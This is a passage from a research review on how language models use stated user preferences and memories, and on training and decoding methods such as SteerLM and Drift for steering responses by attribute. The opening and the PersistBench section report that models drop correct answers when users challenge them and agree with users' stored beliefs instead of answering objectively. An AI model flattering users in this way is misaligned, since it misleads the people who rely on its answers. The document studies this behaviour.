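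A user's opinions probably do more harm than a style preference. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with personas that described a user's demographics and personality. On factual questions, models abandoned correct answers when users challenged them, but adding a persona did not systematically make this worse. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that a user's history can also lead models to give answers that fit the history instead of the facts. The paper's explanation is that models' representations of facts and personal information are entangled, much as Chang and colleagues found for properties of style.

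On questions without a single right answer, a profile can change the substance of the reply. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in users' profiles, 94.8% of the responses switched sides. Profiles also narrowed the models' advice. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the options useful to the user without a profile, but only 34.2% with one. Some users may want a shorter list, but a user who sees only that list can't tell whether the model left out anything important.

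Okite and colleagues propose having the model answer the question without seeing the preference, then using a second prompt to ask it to adjust the answer to the preference without solving the problem again. This reduced Llama 3.3 70B's breakage rate from 5.6% to 1.1%, though the model also followed the preference slightly less often. With Mistral 7B, breakage rose from 26.3% to 30.9%, so the method depends on a model that can edit an answer without damaging it. The second step is also a rewriting task like the ones Chang and colleagues set, so it can keep the facts in Ruth's answers intact and still make her formal answers harder to read.

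## Can models tell when a stated preference applies?

Most of these tests assume that the model should follow the preference. Ruth's preference for short, formal answers suits her questions about ferns, but it would be wrong for a letter of condolence to an old friend.

A model can fail a user who prefers short, formal answers in three ways. It may forget the preference and be unable to repeat it if she asks. It may ignore the preference, writing two chatty pages about ferns even though it could say what she likes. Or it may over-apply the preference and send her grieving friend two stiff sentences.

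### Forgetting and ignoring

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act on a preference stated earlier in a conversation. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. The researchers wrote every question so that an ordinary answer would probably conflict with the preference. Without special prompting, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens.

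That is a few pages of text, which models of that period could easily handle, so they were probably ignoring the preference rather than forgetting it. *Towards Natural Personalization* supports this reading. In its 142,000-token conversations, adding a one-sentence reminder to review the user's past preferences helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini about as much as pasting in the five most relevant earlier exchanges. The reminder contains no information about the user, so the models must have been able to find the preference themselves.

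At 247,000 tokens, pasting in the exchanges helped the two GPT models more than the reminder did. For Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this was already true at 142,000. At those lengths, models do seem to lose track of what the user said. Scores also fell further when more of the unrelated talk came between the preference and the question, so distance matters as well as length.

The same study tested whether models extend a preference to new cases. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons may also want cruelty-free cleaning products. Models did worse on these questions than on ones about the original preference. Extending a preference is useful, but the model must also judge which cases it doesn't cover.

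Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their data made models much better at following preferences. However, every example in such data rewards the model for using the preference, so the model has little chance to learn when to leave it out.

### A comedian writes to the landlord

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a stated preference applies. It gave each of ten invented users a memory of about 152 items, mostly facts. Five of the items were preferences about how the assistant writes: a role such as comedian, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emojis, and a nickname. Models then wrote 39 formal messages for each user, to recipients such as a court clerk, a landlord and a tax official.

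Three of the researchers independently marked which preferences suited which message, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Bold type might suit a letter to a tax official, for example, while jokes would not. This gives two rates:

$$\text{misapplication rate} = \frac{\text{unsuitable preferences applied}}{\text{all unsuitable preferences}}$$

$$\text{appropriate application rate} = \frac{\text{suitable preferences applied}}{\text{all suitable preferences}}$$

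A model would score 100% on both measures if it applied every preference and 0% on both if it ignored its memory, so a large gap between the two scores indicates good judgement. DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each message reflected each preference, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 89% of a sample. The table shows results for the four largest models, first with the standard prompt and then with an added instruction.

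| Model | Suitable applied | Unsuitable applied | Suitable, with instruction | Unsuitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.69% | 86.48% | 84.87% | 12.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.63% | 61.15% | 84.84% | 40.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.93% | 52.99% | 84.75% | 14.04% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.33% | 40.95% | 86.55% | 21.52% |

On average, 3.3 of a user's five preferences were unsuitable for a given message. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro used nearly three of these per message, and GPT-5.2 used more than one. One model wrote to a tenant screening company that the user's rental history looked "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". Another addressed a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models in the study could list every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain these errors.

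Over-application also made some messages less useful. On a five-point scale for how well a message achieved its purpose, Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.86 without the preferences in memory and 3.75 with them. GPT-5.2's score hardly changed.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together, because those that applied more suitable preferences also applied more unsuitable ones. But the four models in the table don't fit this pattern. Their rates for suitable preferences are within 1.4 percentage points of each other, while their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%. The pattern depends heavily on weaker models such as Mistral 7B, which applied fewer preferences of both kinds.

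Reasoning before answering raised both rates in the two model families where the researchers could switch it on and off. In one case, the model's written reasoning simply ticked off each preference, including the school-newsletter format, the sarcasm and the nickname "Joker". In the more successful cases, the model listed the preferences in a similar way but compared each one with the recipient and dropped those that didn't fit.

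The standard prompt may have encouraged the checklist. It follows a template that ChatGPT used in 2025, and it tells the model that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". A model could easily interpret that as an order to use them. The added two-sentence instruction tells the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms.

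This instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication from 86.48% to 12.80%, while its use of suitable preferences fell by less than four points. Its gap between the two rates went from the smallest of any model to the largest. Gemini could therefore already tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, and the ranking under the standard prompt mostly reflected how each model interpreted a vague sentence. The instruction also changed the effect of reasoning, so that the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better on both rates than the version without reasoning. Changing the prompt can thus correct much of the misapplication that prompting causes, at least where the right answer is obvious.

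This test was designed so that it was obvious whether a preference applied. Yoon and colleagues removed cases where judgements might vary between people or cultures, such as a message to a former partner about shared responsibilities. They would probably have removed Ruth's condolence letter too.

### One request in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses subtler cues. Each of its 1,227 pairs combines one preference and one request with two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. Most of the preferences concern what the assistant recommends, such as food, films or activities, rather than how it writes.

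In one pair of situations, the user likes mouth-numbingly hot food and asks what to order at a noodle place. Nobody is sharing the bowl in the first situation, but in the second the user is sharing it with someone who "has been hiccuping after the table sauce", and the model has to work out that it should suggest something milder. The model handles each situation in a separate conversation, with the preference included in a list of 16 memories. The prompt's instructions are to use memories when they are relevant, without forcing them into the answer.

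The test had two forms. In one, models chose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply followed the preference, two departed from it, and one was off topic. In the other, models wrote their own replies. A pair of written replies counted as a success only if the model used the preference where it applied, didn't use it where it didn't apply, and gave a suitable answer both times.

| Model | Both choices right | Both written answers right | Preference used in both written answers |
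|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

A pair of situations about coffee shows the difference between choosing and writing. The user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a counter in a market hall. The user's payment wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When choosing, Claude Opus 5 picked the pour-over for the first situation and the house drip coffee for the second. When writing, it recommended pour-over in the first situation, but its second answer began with "Skip the urn" and advised spending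 the credit on food and walking to another shop for better coffee. The judge model recorded that Claude had used the preference both times and that the second answer didn't suit the situation.

The choosing test probably makes models look better than they are. *Towards Natural Personalization* raises a similar concern about its own multiple-choice questions, where the right option can stand out. Lu, Wu and Zhang checked for this by removing the memories that contained the preferences. Five models still chose the preference-following reply in 30% to 40% of the situations where it belonged, and in only 2% to 3% of those where it didn't. More than half of the gap between the two kinds of situation remained, so much of the models' success must have come from matching replies to situations.

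### Is the scoring too harsh?

The written test may be too strict. In the coffee example, Claude's answer is arguably good advice. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well prefer to wait, though the remaining credit may not buy much food either. Scoring the answer as a failure implies that users should give up a strong preference as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked whether the preference applied in one situation of each pair and not the other. Lu, Wu and Zhang revised the situations in 107 of the 200 pairs that two people then reviewed. Both reviewers agreed with the intended answers for 180 pairs, and agreed that the answers should be reversed for another 16. The eight models were tested on the original situations, so these figures don't show how many of the 1,227 pairs are sound. All 93 unrevised pairs in the sample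 passed the review, though they may have been the clearest ones.

The exclusion of hedged answers doesn't explain the low scores. Lu, Wu and Zhang excluded a pair if either answer offered alternatives without committing to one, such as one dish for eating alone and another for eating with company. Together with unusable outputs, this removed between 74 and 216 pairs per model. Counting all the removed pairs as successes would raise the best score only to about 29%.

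Doubts about the judge are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had already checked the pairs, also scored every written answer, and nobody compared those scores with human judgements. Answers were marked down for even implicit reliance on a preference where it didn't apply, but some answers match a preference by chance. When six of the models wrote without the memories, they still received average scores of 7 to 16 out of 100 for using the preference in those situations.

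With the memories, however, the same models scored between 65 and 84. These averages changed very little with the situation. GPT-6 Astra scored 78 for using the preference where it belonged and 67 where it didn't, and Claude Opus 5's two scores differed by only 1.5 points. This comparison doesn't depend on the strict rule for success. The range of 3.6% to 18.3% probably understates how often models write acceptable answers, but they seem to adjust their writing far too little to the situation.

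Better prompting helped less than it did in the formal messages. A stricter instruction told models to distinguish whether a preference is true from whether it applies. GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the other four models' rates changed by less than five percentage points, and two of them fell. The standard prompt here already asked for some restraint, so the stricter instruction added less. The models' task was also harder, because noticing that a companion can't handle spice is more difficult than knowing not to joke with a court clerk.

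Lu, Wu and Zhang had a model judge whether the preference applied, without writing an answer. It classified the preference as applicable in 87.9% of the situations where it belonged and in 25.2% of those where it didn't. Making that decision before writing the answer might work better, but they didn't test this. Sorting preferences by subject would not be enough, even in systems that retrieve different attributes for different topics, because the same model rated the preference as relevant to the subject in both situations for 98.6% of the pairs.

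### What restraint costs

A cautious model can also fail by leaving out something the user needs. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for both kinds of mistake. The median failure rate was 53% in 200 cases where memories from one part of the user's life had no bearing on a question about another. It was 98% in another 200 cases, where a stored belief or trait might lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. In the remaining 100, where the model needed its memories to answer well, it was 16.5%.

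Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that provoke failures. For the first two figures, they also counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. Under this rule, a model that gives bad answers 30% of the time would fail about 66% of cases if its answers were independent. These two figures therefore don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. The memories did contribute to the failures, though, since failures in the first group became 2 to 12 times rarer when the researchers swapped memories at random between cases.

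GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on unrelated memories, at 4%, but it failed 23% of the cases that called for memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the cases with unrelated memories and 2% of those that called for memory. The trade-off was larger when a strict filter passed the model only memories that resembled the question. Failures from unrelated memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures in the cases that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%.

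Prompts involved a similar trade-off. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed useful personalisation. GEPA, the automated prompt search, found a prompt that balanced the two better. It told the model to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. Like the two sentences that helped Gemini 3 Pro, this prompt gives the model a test to apply to each memory instead of encouraging it to use or ignore them all.

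### Instructions as evidence of what people value

Companies also have to decide how much weight a stated preference should carry. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's October revision kept the chain of command but placed more weight on the purpose behind an instruction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should serve what people value, and that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that.

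On this view, Ruth's "Answer briefly and in a formal tone" is strong evidence of what she wants, but a request for a condolence letter is evidence too. Giving a model room to interpret her words is also risky. A passage from the Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises models that follow instructions only literally, but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user might regret, such as sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision. That prediction would be especially unreliable if, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued, people often construct their preferences only when they have to choose.

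The new Spec also has a subsection on using context, which explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. In one example, a user asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model must not reveal the pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation (Loupia, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, 2026).

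Few people would get that example wrong, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are also too clear to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The wristband with only enough credit for the urn would be a better test. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec advises models to cover both possibilities in an ambiguous request when they can, and to ask when they need to. Lu, Wu and Zhang excluded answers that left both possibilities open, and Yoon and colleagues ruled out asking by telling models to output only the finished message. Both tests therefore leave out ways of handling ambiguity that OpenAI recommends.

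It is too early to say how much the new guidance will help. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The revision also drops most of the Spec's detailed style rules to give users' preferences more influence, so it matters more that models recognise when those preferences don't apply.

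## How are models trained to follow explicit attributes?

A user can write "conciseness: 0.8" in a prompt, but a model that wasn't trained on responses labeled with such numbers has learned no specific meaning for 0.8. Developers can give the number a meaning by training the model on many labeled texts, so that it learns what text with each label tends to look like.

Training models on explicit attributes predates chat assistants. CTRL, a language model from 2019, used control codes, which were labels taken from structure that web text already has, such as its web address or the Reddit forum it came from. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of such labels with a hypothetical model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source from the prompt, as in the Bayesian account, so a few chatty sentences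 can make it write in Reddit's style. If every training text is labeled with its source, a user can name the source instead of leaving the model to infer it.

Control codes take almost no effort to collect because they come from the web along with the text. But they record only where a text came from, so they can't be used to label an answer as short and formal. Somebody has to rate answers for those attributes.

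### From ratings to training examples

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, turned people's ratings into labels in four steps:

1. Train a rating model. Open Assistant, a public set of conversations, comes with human ratings of each response. The researchers took seven of them (quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness), converted each to a whole number from 0 to 9, and trained a model to predict them.
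2. Label the data. The rating model scores about 350,000 further conversations that have no such ratings. It also rescores the original ones, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. Train the main model to produce each response, given the request and the response's values.
4. Have the main model write new responses with quality set to 9, score them with the rating model, and train once more on the results.

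Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a response y given a request x. Step 3 adds the attribute values, a, to what the model is given, and minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid a, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A training example has three parts. The values below are an example from Dong and colleagues, and the fern is invented.

| Part | Text | Does the model learn to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
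| Request | When should I repot a fern? | no |
| Attribute values | quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9, creativity:0, violence:0, helpfulness:5, not_appropriate:0 | no |
| Response | When its roots start asking about a bigger flat. | yes |

This kind of training can make use of bad responses. Ordinary fine-tuning on an insulting reply trains a model to be insulting, but if "toxicity:9" precedes the reply, the model learns what to avoid when the value is 0. To measure the effect on quality, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions. A model trained on the Open Assistant conversations without attribute values scored 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's total. Adding the human ratings to the same conversations raised this to 96.2%, and the full method reached 104.2%. The tests fixed quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0, so they don't show whether users can steer responses by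 changing the values.

### Turning the dials

Dong and colleagues' evidence on that is thin. They gave the model 100 provocative requests at four toxicity settings and scored the replies with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1. At settings of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the average scores were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. Toxicity rose with the setting, but even the highest setting produced mostly mild text.

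For humour, the paper reports only two requests. When asked for a joke, at settings up to 6 the model said it didn't know any, and at 9 it told one, so the change was more abrupt than gradual. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings. At a setting of 6 it added a remark about brushing one's teeth, and at 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!"

Training on attribute values can also damage a model's text. *SteerLM*'s recipe includes large existing datasets, but *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) tried a modified version that learned from the starting model's own responses. The trained model drifted far from the starting model, and its perplexity became very large, meaning its text was improbable as ordinary language.

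SteerLM's seven attributes wouldn't help Ruth much, since they include neither length nor formality. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) added a way to control length, but not formality. They paid about 200 people to rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and trained a SteerLM model on these ratings. As they raised the verbosity setting, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters.

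Complexity changed much less. Turning it up raised the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades, while the texts Chang and colleagues used to set their scale spanned about ten grades. The reading formula may understate the change because it counts only words and syllables. For example, at low complexity, the model explained gravity as a force that pulls things together and causes tides. At high complexity, it included the curvature of spacetime, which takes more knowledge to follow but not necessarily longer words.

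The attributes also affected one another. When Wang and colleagues left the complexity ratings out of training, the reading level fell from 8.7 to 8.0, as one would expect, but it rose to 9.0 when they left out the correctness ratings instead. They think this points to a risk that models learn to sound sophisticated without getting the facts right.

### Making the output match the request

SteerLM learns by imitating responses whose attribute values it has been given. It is never penalised for missing requested values, such as by writing a page when the requested verbosity is 1. In step 4, if a new response misses the requested values, the rating model labels it with the values it did achieve, and the response becomes a correct training example for those values.

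Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, identify this fault in the original method and propose SteerLM 2.0 to correct it. They start from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a model should assign to a response y if someone requests the values a:

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary model, trained without attribute values, writes the response. P(a | x, y) is the probability that the response would receive the requested ratings, which the rating model supplies. Suppose Ruth requests a verbosity of 1, and there are only three possible replies to her question about ferns. (The numbers are invented.)

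| Reply | Ordinary probability | Chance of a verbosity rating of 1 | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 68% |
| A paragraph | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 24% |
| A page | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 7% |

A reply's probability still depends on how likely the ordinary model is to write it, as in the formula for the best model under a given reward. A reply that the ordinary model would almost never write stays unlikely unless the alternatives are even less likely to get the requested ratings.

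No one can apply the rule to every possible response, so SteerLM 2.0 approximates it with samples. The original SteerLM model generates ten responses to each of 20,000 requests. Training then makes a response more likely if the rule gives it more weight than the current model does, and less likely otherwise. Wang and colleagues ran this procedure twice.

They evaluated SteerLM 2.0 at a single setting, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2, because they mainly wanted generally good answers. On MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 Turbo scored out of 10, the new method raised the score from 8.17 to 8.28, but they had also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. Scores fell slightly on two other tests of helpfulness. None of these tests measures whether SteerLM 2.0 follows the requested values more closely, which is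 what it was designed to do.

### Asking for a trade-off instead of a rating

A user can also request a combination of ratings that no response could earn. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A few words can't summarise the play well, so the training data has no such response, and SteerLM's output becomes unpredictable.

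In their own method, directional preference alignment, the user says how much each attribute matters. With $r_1$ for a response's helpfulness and $r_2$ for its verbosity, the user's weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ give it the score

$$R = v_1 r_1 + v_2 r_2, \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$$

The second condition makes the weights a direction, so only their proportions matter. Suppose Ruth's weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. A response rated 8 for helpfulness and 9 for verbosity scores 0.8 × 8 − 0.6 × 9 = 1.0. One rated 7 and 4 scores 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, so it wins despite being less helpful. The first response is one point more helpful but five points more verbose, so it would win only if Ruth's penalty for each point of verbosity were less than a fifth of her weight for helpfulness.

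Some response always scores highest, so every choice of weights can be satisfied. The weights don't specify a length, though. Ruth can say with them that brevity matters almost as much to her as helpfulness, but not that she wants two sentences.

To train the model, Wang and colleagues wrote the weights into the system prompt. In each round after the first, they drew five pairs of weights per request and had the model write 16 responses for each pair. They kept the highest-scoring response and fine-tuned the model on it. After four rounds, their version of Mistral 7B offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than SteerLM, according to the reward model that had chosen its training examples. GPT-4 Turbo also rated it above SteerLM, but only about level with a model trained by direct preference optimisation (Rafailov and colleagues). Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward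 model and GPT-4 Turbo favour different qualities in a response. If so, some of the improvement was specific to the reward model.

The method also covers a narrow range of preferences. Because longer responses tended to get higher helpfulness scores, Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward verbosity, and trained only on helpfulness and verbosity weights between (1, 0) and about (0.71, −0.71). A user who likes long answers would have to enter weights outside that range.

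*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan et al., 2024) combines the two approaches. As in SteerLM, the prompt contains target ratings, and the model learns from responses labelled with the scores they achieved. But the user supplies only weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, and software converts them into targets. With two attributes, the target for any attribute with a weight of at least 0.5 is the highest score in the training data. Below 0.5, the target falls in proportion to the weight. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore set the first target at the maximum and the second 60% of the way up the scale. A simpler conversion, to 70% and 30%, gave worse results, presumably because those targets are lower than the scores the model can achieve.

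High targets on both attributes are hard to learn, because few responses in the training data score well on both. Yang and colleagues therefore had the partly trained model attempt such combinations, discarded those that scored poorly on every attribute, and trained on the rest. The method took 153 hours of GPU time with two rounds of this, compared with 1,477 for reinforcement learning, which took longer because it needed a separate model for each of five sets of weights. *Rewards-in-Context* also achieved better trade-offs, such as between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the scores again came from the reward models that had labelled the training data.

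### Does the training give the number its meaning?

All these methods put numbers in a prompt, and a chat model might understand "verbosity: 1" without special training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this most directly in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2025, first released in October 2024), though they used a single score for overall quality rather than a set of attributes.

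Their method turns each preference pair into two training examples. Suppose a judge model scored one response 9 and the other 8. In the first example, the system prompt asks for a response with a score of 9, and the model learns to prefer the response that got 9. In the second, the prompt asks for an 8, and the model learns to prefer the response that got 8. Ordinary preference training would only push the model away from the response that got 8, although it is nearly as good.

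Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B this way and then changed the goal in the system prompt. They also gave the highest goal to a copy of the model trained on the same pairs in the ordinary way. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each model's answers over reference answers, with and without a correction for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

| Training | Goal in the prompt | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate, uncorrected |
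|---|---|---|---|
| With goals | 10 | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| With goals | 8 | 28.7% | 25.6% |
| With goals | 6 | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 24.4% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary | none | 21.5% | 19.4% |

The number clearly affects the trained model. Asking the ordinary model for a 10 also seems to help a little, by about three points, but it still scores nearly seven points below the trained model with the same prompt. The number's effect therefore comes mostly from the training. The comparison includes only a goal of 10, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary model also gets worse when the prompt asks for a 6.

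The meaning of a setting also depends on whose ratings the model learned from. The responses in *HelpSteer2* are three times as long as those in *HelpSteer*, yet their average verbosity rating is only 2.0, compared with 1.5. Wang and colleagues therefore lowered their default verbosity setting from 4 to 2 when they moved to the newer data. If Ruth had saved "verbosity: 1" with the older model, an update could have made her answers longer without any change to her settings.

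### What ratings cost

Dong and colleagues expected ratings to cost about a tenth as much as preference comparisons. A person rates each response only once, whereas comparing every pair among nine responses takes 36 judgements. *HelpSteer2* also points out that a rating of 4 is supposed to mean the same for any request, unlike a reward learned from pairs.

People disagree about what a score of 4 means. *HelpSteer* used one rater per response. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 people and had at least three of them rate each response. They showed each rater two responses to the same request in succession, so that comparing them would make the scores more consistent. They excluded about half of the ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batch to 0.79 in the final data, partly because they dropped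 responses whose helpfulness was in dispute. Agreement on verbosity reached only 0.55, so a model can't learn a sharp difference between a verbosity of 2 and 3 from these ratings.

Some attributes also hardly vary independently. In *HelpSteer2*, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, so few responses are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but incorrect. A model trained on this data has little chance to learn the difference, and a user who changes one attribute will probably change both. Verbosity, the attribute Ruth wants to lower, is less tied to helpfulness. Their correlation was 0.26 in *HelpSteer* and 0.06 in *HelpSteer2*, so the data evidently included enough short, helpful answers for a model to learn from.

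She can't set formality, though, because neither dataset rates it. The closest she can get is to set humour to 0. Adding formality, or any other unrated attribute, would require new ratings, a new rating model and another round of training.

### A list that nobody has to choose

Castillo and colleagues try to avoid choosing attributes in advance. They start with 65,536 features that an existing tool had found in the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. A language model discarded the unclear features, then software merged similar ones and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This left 844 units, each described in words. The researchers labelled every stretch of training text with some of the units it contained and some it lacked. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with these labels from the start, instead of adding them in fine-tuning. A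 separate part of the model processes the labels, and the text can't alter them.

Users don't have to know the 844 units. They can describe what they want in a sentence, and software converts that sentence into a setting for each unit. The conversion is rough. On concepts the software had not seen before, its settings had an average similarity of 0.41 to those calculated from example texts, where 1 would be a perfect match.

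Castillo and colleagues tested 100 concepts and had a judge model score how clearly each one appeared in the responses. Their model expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia 2.8B, a model of similar size, did with an ordinary prompt. It expressed them about as strongly as two stronger models did when prompted, though its answers were worse overall. They also fine-tuned two versions of Pythia on the conversations they had written to teach their own model to follow concepts. The version given a SteerLM-style list of units with levels expressed the concepts less strongly than their own model, while the version given a plain-language instruction expressed them more strongly.

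A sentence steered Pythia better than a list of numbered attributes when both versions were trained on the same conversations. Castillo and colleagues say the comparison favours the instruction, because 844 units may only approximate a concept that a sentence can name exactly. Their own model kept to a concept better than either version of Pythia when other text in the prompt conflicted with it.

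Automatic labelling also requires computing power. It took 5–10% of the computing budget, and the share was that low only because training repeated the same text nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that with fresh text throughout, labelling would need about half as much computing as the training itself. Few developers can afford to train a model from the start, and the rest may prefer to apply attributes while an existing model generates its answer.

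## How can explicit attributes steer a model without retraining it?

Software can apply named attributes to an existing model by adjusting the probabilities of the next token, adding vectors to the model's activations, or putting selected words in the prompt. Each method requires knowing which attributes the user wants. Ruth doesn't have to state her preferences, because software can estimate them from her past choices between responses.

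### From choices to weights

Drift, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, starts with 41 candidate attributes, each defined by a system prompt such as "You are a humorous AI assistant." A small language model calculates how much each prompt raises or lowers the probability of responses the user has already judged, compared with the neutral prompt "You are an AI assistant." With $s_i$ for the prompt of attribute i and $s_0$ for the neutral prompt, the attribute's score on one preference pair is

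$$d_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, s_i)}{\pi(y_w \mid x, s_0)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, s_i)}{\pi(y_l \mid x, s_0)}$$

This is the gap in implicit reward between the two responses, with β = 1. It is positive if the attribute's prompt favours the response the user preferred.

Drift averages each attribute's score over all the user's pairs, which gives $\bar{d}_i$, and looks for the weights $p_i$ that make $\sum_i p_i \bar{d}_i$ as large as possible. Doubling every weight would double this total, so Kim and colleagues require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. The best weights are then the average scores divided by a common number:

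$$p_i = \frac{\bar{d}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \bar{d}_j^{\,2}}}$$

Suppose Ruth's average scores are 4 for concise, 3 for formal and 0 for everything else. The square root of 16 + 9 is 5, so her weights are 0.8 and 0.6. (The PRISM language learner's scores, such as 1.46 for concise, are averages from before this division.)

Drift finds these weights without training, and a new choice only changes the averages. With 50 examples per user, it predicted choices better than a small reward model trained on 500. But it scores each attribute separately, so if Ruth's short replies also tended to be modest, "modest" would get a high weight whether or not she cares about modesty. A regression might separate the two, but the form of logistic regression that Kim and colleagues tried was unstable with few examples. The squares of the weights also always add up to 1, so someone who chose at random would get weights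 as large overall as someone with firm tastes.

### Changing the next token

To generate an answer, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. At each step, the large model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. The small model computes its own logits under the neutral prompt ($h_0$) and under each attribute's prompt ($h_i$). Drift adds the weighted differences to the large model's logits:

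$$h = h_{\text{large}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i p_i \,(h_i - h_0)$$

Kim and colleagues set β to 0.5. Suppose the small model would start Ruth's answer with "Great" 10% of the time under the neutral prompt and 5% of the time under the concise one. With a weight of 0.8, Drift multiplies the large model's probability of "Great" by $(0.05/0.10)^{0.8/0.5}$, or about 0.33, and then rescales all the probabilities. A weight of −0.8 would roughly triple the probability before rescaling. The formula gives the weight's exact effect on each token.

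Most of the evidence on generated text comes from ten invented personas. GPT-4 Turbo chose between responses as each persona would, and Drift learned from 100 of these choices. A GPT judge preferred Drift's answers to those of the unmodified Llama 8B 63% of the time, compared with 52% for a version of the model fine-tuned on the same choices by direct preference optimisation. For real PRISM users, Kim and colleagues offer only case studies, because they could not ask those users to judge new answers.

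Drift also takes a lot of computation to run. With seven attributes, the small model has to process eight prompts for every token. The method also requires both models to divide text into tokens the same way.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, replace the attribute prompts with one trained reward model. The user states a preference in words, and the reward model converts it into weights w on features of the text, φ. At each step, PAD takes the main model's ten likeliest tokens and picks the one with the highest

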